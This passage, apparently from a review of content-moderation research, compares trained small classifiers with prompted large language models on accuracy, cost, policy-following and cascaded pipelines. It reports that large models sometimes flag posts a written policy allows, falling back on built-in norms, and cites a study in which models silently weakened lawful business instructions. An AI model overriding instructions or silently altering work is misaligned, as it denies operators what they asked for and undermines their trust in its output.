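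GPT-4o flagged too little on Reddit but too much in French, where it caught 99 per cent of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the acceptable ones. Whether a prompted model flags too much or too little seems to depend on the rule and the community, so a platform cannot assume that a large model will be cautious about flagging.

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Singapore, comes closest to training both small and large models. It describes a classifier that the government's technology agency built for local speech, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The classifier is cheap to train and run because the part that the agency trains has only 0.85 million parameters and can be retrained in less than two minutes. But it depends on large models. It works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a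 text, which come from a much larger model hosted by OpenAI. Three LLMs labelled its training data, after the researchers checked which models agreed best with six human annotators.

On a Singlish benchmark, LionGuard 2, which was trained on local examples, had an F1 score of 88.1 per cent. The best commercial system, from Amazon, scored 69.6 per cent, and Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety model from Meta, scored 55.2 per cent. Llama Guard 3 caught up once Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it on Singlish data too. It then scored 89.8 per cent, against 85.8 per cent for an early version of LionGuard 2, and both scored about 82 per cent on the researchers' own test set. But Llama Guard 3 needed 16 hours of training on a data-centre graphics card, while LionGuard 2 needed one minute on an ordinary processor.

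Training data mattered more than the choice of model. LionGuard 2 averaged 80.3 per cent when Tan and colleagues trained it only on Singaporean comments, and 45.3 per cent when they trained it only on public English datasets. It was weaker where local data were scarce, as in Tamil, where it scored 66.6 per cent and Google's filter scored 73.4 per cent.

An 8-billion-parameter model is still small, so the Singapore result doesn't show what a trained model of GPT-4o's class could do. *From BERT to Qwen* (Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta, 2025), a student project, also trained both smaller and larger models, but its largest trained model had only 0.5 billion parameters. That model was slightly better than two smaller encoders at recognising hate speech.

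### Speed and price

If accuracy is close, cost may decide which model to use. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared trained encoders with prompted LLMs at January 2026 prices. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive and sorting texts by topic, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about moderation, but the times and prices should be similar for posts of the same length. The table gives F1 scores, median response times and costs per million decisions for single sentences and for full reviews.

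| Model | Sentences: F1 | Time | Cost | Full reviews: F1 | Time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT, trained | 93.5% | 98 ms | $5 | 92.7% | 235 ms | $12 |
| BERT, trained | 94.4% | 147 ms | $8 | 93.4% | 480 ms | $25 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 87.0% | 377 ms | $192 | 96.1% | 345 ms | $843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 91.8% | 1,394 ms | $327 | 96.5% | 1,313 ms | $1,175 |

The prompted models cost roughly 25 to 95 times as much as the encoders. The difference in speed was smaller, and GPT-4o was faster than BERT on full reviews because BERT ran on only two CPU cores. For game chat, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen estimated that DistilBERT would cost $5 per million messages and GPT-4 about $1,400.

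At these prices, a GPT-4o decision costs well under a tenth of a cent, much less than the "cents per call" that Chakrabarti and colleagues gave. But moderation prompts can be much longer than these. One cent buys 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of GPT-4o input, and a detailed policy could easily use that many. Adding a 1,000-token policy to each prompt would cost another $2,500 per million posts, before any discount for repeated text.

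The encoder prices leave out training and labels, and they apply only to a server that is always busy. At 10 cents per label, 8,000 labels would cost $800, which would also pay for about 4 million GPT-4o decisions on single sentences or about 1 million on full reviews. A small forum may never handle that many posts, so prompting could be cheaper for it unless its moderators' past removals already provide free labels.

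### Untrained models on Bluesky

Chou and colleagues did not train the seven models they tested. They gave each one Bluesky's short definitions of "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" and asked whether each post fitted. Four of the models were proprietary: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The other three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with about 9 to 30 billion parameters. These three write out their reasoning before they answer, and each fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

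The open models caught 81 to 97 per cent of violations and left alone 91 to 100 per cent of acceptable posts. The proprietary models caught 72 to 98 per cent and left alone 93 to 99 per cent. On rudeness, the seven models agreed with Bluesky's own labels on 84 to 91 per cent of posts, which is within the 83 to 92 per cent range for agreement between people. No model was best on all three labels.

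The recall and specificity figures are somewhat inflated because they cover only posts on which Bluesky's moderators and both researchers agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. Chou and colleagues also ran GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked at least 130 posts per model in each test, and as many as 324 in the test on threats. They counted every blocked post as a "yes", so the filter made those decisions instead of the models. They left 43 posts out of the rudeness test because gpt-oss-20b, one of the open models, had not finished reasoning within the length limit.

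The paper's abstract and body disagree about which error was more common. According to the abstract, the models were better at leaving acceptable posts alone than at catching rude ones, but better at catching violations when it came to intolerance and threats. The body reports the opposite. On rudeness, the models caught 95 to 98 per cent of violations and left alone 91 to 96 per cent of acceptable posts. On intolerance and threats, they left alone 98 to 100 per cent of acceptable posts, but most of them missed substantially more violations. The overall ranges fit the body's version, because if the models caught at least 95 per cent of rude posts, the lowest catch rate of 72 per cent must come from intolerance or threats.

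The Bluesky and Reddit studies both tested GPT-4o. It agreed with moderators on 66 per cent of the Reddit comments and at least 84 per cent of the Bluesky posts, so the difference in results probably comes more from the task than from newer models. Rudeness means much the same thing in most places, and the Bluesky test compared labelled posts with random ones, most of which were probably harmless. Reddit's moderators also enforced local customs that the written rules may not have made clear.

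### Newer models and older labels

Newer models have replaced all those in the Reddit test, large and small. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) reports a more recent comparison that includes GPT-5-chat. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of posts that crowd workers had marked as hateful, offensive or normal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had already learned from a broader collection of toxic posts before it trained on 256 examples of each label. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5-chat. With all the training data, a Llama model reached 0.72.

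The small model's lead over GPT-5-chat is slight and may have the same cause as the lead on Reddit. Crowd workers draw the line between "hateful" and "offensive" partly out of group habit, which a model can learn from their labels but not through better general reasoning. Examples in the prompt could in principle teach it too, but when Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples, its score fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

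A model trained on a community's past moderation decisions can also go out of date. Zhan and colleagues trained and tested on comments from the same nine months, so their results do not show how well a model trained on 2016 decisions would predict decisions from a later year. They acknowledge the problem and suggest continuing to train the small models as moderators make new decisions. Tan and colleagues made a harder test for LionGuard 2 by splitting their comments by date.

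## Tests in which the model must follow a written policy

The best argument for paying for a large model is that it can apply a new rule as soon as the platform edits the policy text. Willner (2026) argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that interpreting policy has always been harder than handling the volume of posts.

Small models can now follow a written policy too, and they do nearly as well as large ones in their developers' tests, though there is less independent evidence. Large models sometimes flag posts that the policy allows, apparently because they learned in training that such posts are bad.

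### One post, opposite labels

To make CoPE follow the written policy, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on posts whose correct label changes from one policy to the next. They call this contradictory example training.

Suppose that the training data contain two posts and three policies on insults:

| Post | Policy A: no insults at all | Policy B: no insults to other users | Policy C: no insults to match officials |
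|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot" | Violation | Violation | Acceptable |
| "That referee is an idiot" | Violation | Acceptable | Violation |

A model that ignores the policy gives a post the same label every time, so it can get at most four of the six right. Policy C would be an odd rule for a real platform, but that doesn't matter for training as long as the correct answer is clear.

The real training data cover seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each subject, the researchers wrote a moderate policy with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They then wrote four variants in different words, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five slightly altered versions of each policy, for example by deleting only one group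 from a list of protected groups. A subject could have 15 to 25 policies, all applied to the same posts.

CoPE-A is a version of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these examples. It reads a policy and a post and outputs 1 or 0, with no explanation.

All the policies can be applied from the text alone. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so their results provide little evidence of how well models can moderate misinformation or threats that may be jokes.

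### Two wordings of one policy

Contradictory training works only if each policy gives one right answer for each post. With a vague policy, the model can do well by guessing what most people would find offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore used a method they call binocular labelling to search for vague wording.

A person writes a policy, such as "Remove insults aimed at another user". Claude 3 Opus, an LLM, rewords it without changing the meaning, perhaps as "Delete abusive remarks directed at a fellow participant". SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, then labels a large set of posts twice, once under each wording.

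The researchers read only the posts whose two labels differ. For example, "Only an idiot would believe that", posted in reply to another user, might be a violation under one wording and acceptable under the other. A reviewer chooses the label that fits the original policy better, and the team rewrites the policy to make such cases clear. They repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

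This saves much human labelling, but it finds only the mistakes that change with the wording. If GPT-4 misreads both versions in the same way, the labels match and nobody checks them. The procedure measures agreement between two runs of GPT-4, although Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers. People who read the policy might agree less often.

### The 9-billion-parameter model against GPT-4o

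The first test used posts and policy variants that the researchers had held back from training. They published results for five of the seven subjects and for Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset made by other researchers.

| Test | CoPE-A precision | CoPE-A recall | CoPE-A F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 97% | 78% | 87% |
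| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 78% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 93% | 87% | 90% | 64% | 89% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 100% | 17% | 30% |

CoPE-A scored lowest on harassment, but this was also where it beat GPT-4o by the most. About three in ten of CoPE-A's flags were wrong, while GPT-4o made no wrong flags but missed five of every six violations. The researchers don't know whether harassment is harder to judge than other subjects or their labels were inconsistent. GPT-4o may have missed so many violations because of how it read these particular policies, rather than because it can't recognise harassment.

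On Ethos, the only outside dataset in the table, CoPE-A and GPT-4o tied. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two safety models with fixed categories of harm, did almost as well, scoring 83 and 82 per cent. Since these two models can't adapt to a new policy, their scores suggest that Ethos mainly tests whether a model recognises ordinary hate speech. CoPE-A's result is some evidence that it works on other people's labels, but not that it can follow an unusual rule.

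The paper claims that CoPE equals or beats "frontier models", but the only one in these results is GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier.

### CoPE-B against GPT-5.4

In May 2026, Zentropi compared CoPE-B, its second-generation model, with newer competing models. CoPE-B had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison also included OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons about a supplied policy before it answers, and Gemma 4, which Zentropi fine-tuned to make CoPE-B.

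| F1 | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Gemma 4, before fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
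| Violence | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from the toxicity and violence categories. GPT-5.4 matches or beats it in the other five, averaging 0.84 to CoPE-B's 0.82. If only toxicity were excluded, the two models would be almost level.

Chakrabarti and colleagues' policy defines toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59 per cent of its flags were wrong. It may have flagged rude remarks about people outside the conversation, which are toxic in the everyday sense but acceptable under this policy. If so, CoPE-B did better because it followed the written definition more closely.

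Another possibility is that CoPE-B has learned how Zentropi writes and labels its policies. The test policies and posts were new to the model, but they came from the same company's dataset as the training examples. Fine-tuning raised scores over Gemma 4's by 15 points on toxicity and 12 on violence, but lowered them on drugs and sexual content. The average gain was only about 5 points, so an ordinary open model could already apply most of these policies fairly well.

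In the same comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 3 points higher than gpt-oss-20b, the general model of the same size, and about the same as gpt-oss-120b. This gives a rough idea of the effect of its safety training. It is slower than CoPE-B because it has to write out its reasoning, while CoPE-B answers in a single step.

### How small the test was

Zentropi does not say how many posts it used, but the number of violations in each test can be estimated from the recall figures, because recall is the share of violations that the model caught. The figures for violence are all consistent with 39 violations. For example, a recall of 0.051 is 2 out of 39. The figures for toxicity are consistent with 33 violations and those for drugs with 30. The actual numbers could be larger, especially for toxicity and drugs, where there are fewer distinct figures to check.

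If there were 33 toxic posts, CoPE-B caught 28 of them, and its true recall could be from about 69 to 93 per cent. GPT-5.4 caught all 33 but flagged about 80 posts, while CoPE-B flagged about 37. Such a large difference in false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gap on violence is less certain, and CoPE-B's overall lead of three points is too small to show that it is better.

The choice of test also changes the scores a lot. CoPE-A's F1 score for hate speech was 91 per cent in the 2025 paper and 81 per cent on the 2026 test, which used relabelled data. Its score fell from 90 to 77 per cent for toxicity but rose from 89 to 95 per cent for sexual content.

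LLMs helped to produce the 2026 labels, in a process with four passes. Zentropi has optimised the model for US English and warns that it may do worse in other languages. It also advises against using CoPE-B for high-stakes moderation decisions without human review, unless the platform has first tested and adapted it. (The wording is "zero shot use without human review".)

Upgrading takes some work even with a model that follows written policies. Zentropi tells customers moving from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to set their confidence thresholds again, because the new model is more confident on average. It also recommends that they revise their policies, since the wording that worked best for the old model may not suit the new one.

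### Whether the decision changes with the policy

A model can get a high average F1 without following the policy, because many posts would get the same label under any sensible policy. Zentropi has a separate benchmark for "steerability", the ability to apply different policies to the same content. The score below for CoPE-B-A4B, the model tested in May, comes from Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026). The other scores come from its *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026).

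| Model | Steerability |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |
| CoPE-B-S1 (October 2026) | 0.766 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 |
| CoPE-B-A4B (May 2026) | 0.634 |
| Jev | 0.622 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 |

The May CoPE-B model beat GPT-5.4 on average F1 but was 14 points behind it on steerability. That makes it less likely that its higher F1 came from following policies more closely. The October model, which Zentropi trained on more subjects, almost matched GPT-5.4 on steerability. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than both CoPE models, so size does not explain the ranking.

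Zentropi also designed this benchmark, so the near-tie needs an independent check. If it is confirmed, the models differ far more in price than in performance. At the listed prices, processing a 1,000-token policy with each of a million posts would cost $2,500 with GPT-5.4 and $10 with CoPE-B-S1.

CoPE-B-S1 and Jev are "decision models", which return scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Such models became popular after TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI and Amazon soon released their own, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026).

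### PolicyLM and the single-clause edit

Musubi, a moderation company, makes decision models small enough for live chat. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B in October. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, takes a platform's own policy as input and scores several categories at once. According to Сизов, Musubi says the model takes less than 50 milliseconds per message and needs no retraining when the policy changes.

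Baseten, a hosting company, makes more cautious claims about a smaller version with 1 billion parameters. Its page, *PolicyLM-1B*, says the model's decisions depend mostly on the content rather than on a close reading of each clause. A platform can give the model a whole policy, but changing one rule will not reliably change the decision.

This is a serious limitation because platforms often change policies one clause at a time. If a forum added an exception allowing insults aimed at referees, the model might still flag them. The announcement of PolicyLM-1.7B doesn't mention the problem, so it is unclear whether the larger model also has it.

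The PolicyLM-1B page also advises "Triage, not authority": platforms should send the model's flags to review and let a person or a stronger model decide on bans and takedowns. The policy and the post together must fit within 2,048 tokens, a limit too short for many detailed rulebooks. CoPE-B can take 256,000 tokens.

### Twelve kinds of violation at once

Large models also have trouble with written policies. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 of them on two tasks with 3,400 items in total. In the first task, the model read 1,400 posts and had to list every kind of violation in each, from 12 categories. Most of the posts that broke a rule broke at least two.

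Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of only 0.54. Micro-F1 pools the decisions from all categories into one score, so common categories count for more. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

Suppose a test contains 500 insults and 30 posts promoting drugs. A model correctly labels 450 of the insults and makes 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.9. It finds only 6 of the drug posts and makes 24 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.2. The macro-F1 is 0.55, the average of the two. The micro-F1 is 0.86, because most of the posts are insults, which the model handled well.

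The gap was similar for other strong models. Claude Sonnet 4 had a micro-F1 of 0.83 and a macro-F1 of 0.58. The test included 575 insults but only 34 cases of drug abuse and 38 of age discrimination, so a platform that looked only at micro-F1 could miss serious weaknesses in the rarer categories. Overlooking a second violation matters less if the platform removes the post anyway than if it sends, say, threats to a special team.

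Some of the misses may be errors in the reference labels. One comment accuses white Americans of breeding and fighting dogs to make money for drugs. Its reference label is drug abuse, which the instructions define as encouraging, glorifying or explaining drug use or trafficking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all omitted that label, apparently correctly. With only 34 drug labels, a few such cases would noticeably lower the macro-F1.

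Three LLMs, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, produced the labels, and people decided only when all three disagreed. The same models were also tested, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored near the top. Labelling the data may have given them an advantage, although GLM-4.5 matched their scores without having helped to label it. Many of the posts are also artificial, because another model merged shorter texts to create posts with multiple violations.

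### Rules that allow insults

The second task is closer to a change of policy. Dong and colleagues applied four sets of rules to the same 2,000 posts. They instructed the model to allow everything unless a rule clearly forbade it, and not to invent further rules. The F1 scores below are for models given no examples.

| Setting | Forbidden | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
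| News livestream | Hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; class discrimination; immoral behaviour | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Esports chat | Hate based on sexual orientation or religion; gender insults; disability discrimination | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Shopping reviews | All insults; immoral behaviour; hate based on nationality or sexual orientation | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Coding forum | All hate; prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about appearance | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
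| Average | | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The models did best on shopping reviews, where the rules forbid all insults, and much worse in esports chat, where most insults are allowed. Dong and colleagues conclude that models fall back on their safety training when a rule permits something that sounds offensive.

Some individual answers support this. Under rules that allowed insults, GPT-4o mini flagged an insulting comment about a woman, with the incorrect explanation that the rules prohibited insults. In another setting, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a remark mocking a millennial, although the rules allowed prejudice about age. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly left the insult up, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly left up the remark about the millennial.

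The scores themselves are weaker evidence, because the four sets of rules forbid very different shares of posts. Judging by the label counts, the shopping rules forbid at least 30 per cent of posts and perhaps more than half, while the esports rules forbid a quarter at most. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 72 per cent on shopping reviews to 51 per cent in esports chat, but some fall was to be expected because fewer esports posts break the rules. If half the posts broke the shopping rules and a fifth broke the esports rules, the precision of a model with the same recall and false-positive rate in both settings would drop from 72 to 39 per cent.

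Rarity is less likely to explain the low scores on the coding forum, whose rules probably cover more posts than the esports rules. The models had to separate prejudice, which the forum forbade, from insults, most of which it allowed. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped most in this setting, raising the F1 of six models by 6 to 9 points. The average gain across all four settings was 3 points.

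A more direct test would count how often a model changes its decision when the rule changes and the post stays the same. Dong and colleagues had the data to do this but reported only precision and F1 for each set of rules. The evidence therefore shows that models sometimes follow their built-in norms instead of the written rule, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Smaller models and longer reasoning

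GMP includes few small models. Dong and colleagues left out Qwen3-4B because it could not reliably follow the instructions or return its answers in the required format. Qwen3-30B, which is small in the sense that it uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 7 points below Claude Sonnet 4. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 0.58, only 3 points below Claude Sonnet 4. Neither had special training for moderation, so these results do not show what a model like CoPE would score.

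Dong and colleagues also left out gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which often gave no usable answer. The smaller model failed on 92 per cent of posts in the first task. They call these failures refusals, but most were empty responses and may have had another cause. On the same 2,000 posts, gpt-oss-20b failed on 94 per cent under the news rules and 33 per cent under the coding rules. In the Bluesky test by Chou and colleagues, the same model sometimes ran out of space before it finished reasoning, which could also produce an empty response. It answered most of the Bluesky posts, so a platform should check its set-up before concluding that the model refuses the task.

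More reasoning did not consistently help. In the first task, turning on DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning mode lowered its macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 and raised its average response time from about 10 to 70 seconds. In the task with changing rules, reasoning raised its F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off. That is sound advice for the first task, but two models with opposite results are too few to show whether it holds for changing rules. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends turning on its own 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies and turning it off for standard ones.

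### Outside tests and current models

The Bluesky study comes closest to an independent test of small models given a written policy. The open models it tested did roughly as well as the proprietary ones. But Bluesky's definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats are close to the everyday meanings of those words, so a model could do well without relying much on the policy's wording.

ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) invited moderators to an online workshop in October, where they could try their own rules on several open models, including PolicyLM. Each participant was to bring three to five examples, which is enough to expose a misunderstanding but too few to measure an error rate.

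None of these tests includes the current leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from a test of office work. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. The rate was 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest of the 15, 29.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 13.8 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

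Drafting a contract is a different task from labelling a post, so these rates do not apply to moderation. But they show that newer models still sometimes follow their own judgement instead of an instruction. The low steerability score of Claude Opus 4.6 could have the same cause, but that model is older and was tested differently.

Long rulebooks may cause the opposite problem, making models flag too little. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether responses from AI systems broke certain rules. Models often found a violation when they checked one rule alone but found none when the same rule was part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a response recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the response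 against OpenAI's full specification, which contains that rule. Every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew.

If the same happens with users' posts, a platform that puts its whole rulebook into one prompt will miss violations that a rule-by-rule check would catch. Checking each rule separately takes more computation, because the model must process the post once for every rule. Zentropi says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to answer several policy questions independently in one pass, but still suggests rechecking low-confidence decisions one policy at a time before taking a sensitive action.

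## Company reports on pipelines that combine small and large models

Large platforms usually combine LLMs with smaller models to keep costs down. An LLM may check only the posts that a cheap filter flags, review one copy of an image that appears in many ads, or label the examples used to train a small classifier.

Most public evidence about these pipelines comes from the companies that run them. Only their engineers can measure how a system performs on real traffic and what it costs to run. But their reports usually give the improvement over an older system instead of the error rate, and they rarely include the base rate, results by language or the designs that failed.

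### A cheap filter before the LLM

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok runs on its videos. The first stage, the router, turns each new video into an embedding and compares it with a bank of "seed videos" that represent known risks. TikTok can cover a new kind of violation by adding seed videos, without retraining the router. The router drops 97.5 per cent of videos and passes the rest to the ranker, a model that reads both images and text and answers "Yes" or "No". The ranker is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, so it is large only in comparison with the router.

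The saving depends on how much the filter passes on. Every item goes through the small model, at a cost of c_small, and a share p also goes through the large one, at a cost of c_large. The average cost per item is therefore:

c_small + p × c_large

Valdes Gonzalez measured a price of $5 per million single sentences for a trained DistilBERT and $192 for GPT-4o, about 38 times as much.

| Share passed to the LLM | Cost per million items | Compared with the LLM alone |
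|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | $5.19 | 3% |
| 2.5% | $9.80 | 5% |
| 10% | $24.20 | 13% |
| 43% | $87.56 | 46% |
| 62% | $124.04 | 65% |

When the filter sends one item in a thousand to the large model, the small model accounts for almost all of the cost. Sending 25 times as many adds less than $5 per million items, so limiting the large model to very few items saves little money and risks missing more violations.

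Wang and colleagues report that their cascade costs 1.5 per cent as much as running the large model on everything. With p at 2.5 per cent, the formula gives more than 2.5 per cent, whatever the router costs. They don't explain the difference.

Some cascades send a much larger share of cases to the large model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes one that checks prompts to AI systems, in which an encoder with 147 million parameters passes uncertain cases to a model with 8 billion. The pair had an F1 of 77.4 per cent when the encoder passed on 43 per cent of prompts, and 81.1 per cent when it passed on 62 per cent.

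The width of the uncertain band determines that share. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. It passes on items that score between 0.10 and 0.20 if the margin is 0.05, and items that score between 0 and 0.30 if the margin is 0.15. The wider band could include nearly all posts on a platform where most are harmless.

### Violations that the filter drops

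An LLM can't correct a mistake on a post it never receives. If the filter passes on a share *r*₁ of the violations and the LLM catches a share *r*₂ of those, the cascade's recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂, which can't exceed *r*₁ however good the LLM is.

If a router drops 975,000 of a million videos, and one in a thousand of those breaks the rules, it misses 975 violations. If a fifth of the remaining 25,000 videos break the rules, even a perfect ranker can find only 5,000 of the 5,975 violations, or 84 per cent. A ranker that catches nine in ten of those 5,000 finds 75 per cent of all violations.

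TikTok's offline test can't measure how many violations the router misses, because Wang and colleagues drew all 50,000 test videos from those the router passed on. They acknowledge that the router may miss violations. It is probably most likely to miss a new kind of violation that resembles none of the seed videos. To measure how many it misses, TikTok would have to check a random sample of the videos that the router dropped.

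A second route to the slower model can reduce the amount of harmful content that the first stage misses. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a child-safety system whose first stage takes 11.7 milliseconds per image. An image goes on to the second stage if the first flags it as suspicious or if the software detects any text in it, so an innocent picture with a threatening caption still gets a closer check. The developers withhold the models' names and sizes, so outsiders can't reproduce the system.

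On the videos that TikTok's router passed on, the ranker had an F1 of 61.3 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for a conventional classifier. The difference is 24.5 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 66.5 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the multimodal model scored only 31.3 per cent, so the improvement came from training it for the task. They say the fine-tuning took 2 per cent of the human-labelled data that the conventional classifier needed.

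They also ran a live trial on 12 unnamed kinds of violation. Automatic actions against videos rose by 41 per cent and precision by 19 per cent. If both figures are relative to the old system, correct actions rose by about 68 per cent. The change in wrong actions depends on the old system's precision, which they don't give. Wrong actions rose by 14 per cent if half of the old system's actions were right, but fell by two-thirds if 80 per cent were.

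### One review for many copies

Google's ad system contains many identical or nearly identical images, and an LLM needs to review only one from each group. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that began with 400 million images from 30 days of ads. It selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or scored highly on an older model. It then removed duplicates, inactive ads and images that already had labels, and took a varied sample of the rest. About 400,000 images, or one in a thousand, reached the LLM. If each review cost one cent, this would cut the LLM bill from $4 million to $4,000.

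Policy experts wrote and tested the question for the LLM, such as whether an image contained sexually suggestive content. The pipeline then copied each answer to near-duplicate images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. It also used the labelled images to find similar ones in the next round.

If the LLM wrongly rejects an image with 500 near-duplicates, copying its label may cause the system to block all 500 ads. Two similar images may also differ in a detail that matters to the moderation decision. Qiao and colleagues got better results when they measured similarity with a model trained on more than one type of content, such as images and text together.

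The pipeline labelled roughly twice as many images as Google's older model, with higher precision. It helped prevent more than 15 per cent of the views that image ads breaking the policy on sexual content would otherwise have received. The results cover only that policy. Qiao and colleagues do not give the precision figures or say how many of the remaining views Google's other systems prevented.

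Google has since used LLMs more widely in ad enforcement. According to *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report* (Rodriguez, 2025), the company made more than 50 improvements to its LLMs in 2024, which helped it spot signs of fraud, such as illegitimate payment details, while advertisers were setting up their accounts.

### LLMs as teachers of small models

An LLM that only labels training data adds nothing to the cost of later decisions. At $192 per million posts, labelling a million examples costs $192 once, while running the LLM on a billion posts a day would cost $192,000 a day. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, calls LLMs that label training data "data amplifiers".

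Google uses an LLM to train a smaller model to catch ads that are offensive only when shown with particular searches. An ad for a "night out dress" is harmless by itself, but not when someone is searching for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google fine-tuned a Gemini model on human labels and had it label billions of search-and-ad pairs. A much smaller student model was trained on the Gemini model's labels alone. The student is now part of a system that handles about 100 billion pairs a day, and it runs on only about 100 ordinary processors and 10 of Google's AI chips.

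In a live test, the student model reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80 per cent compared with an older classifier, at the same false-positive rate. The older classifier was trained on human labels, but it also had a simpler design, so the teacher's labels may not explain the whole improvement.

The student model blocks about one pair in 10,000, so it can't be blocking much more than 0.01 per cent of acceptable pairs. If it checks all 100 billion pairs, it still blocks about 10 million a day, and the Google team does not report how many of those blocks are correct.

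Another Gemini model judged the live test. When this judge disagreed with human specialists on difficult examples, a panel of policy experts agreed with the judge more often. But the teacher and the judge belong to the same family of models, and any errors they share would make the student look better than it is. The researchers gave the two models different architectures to reduce that risk.

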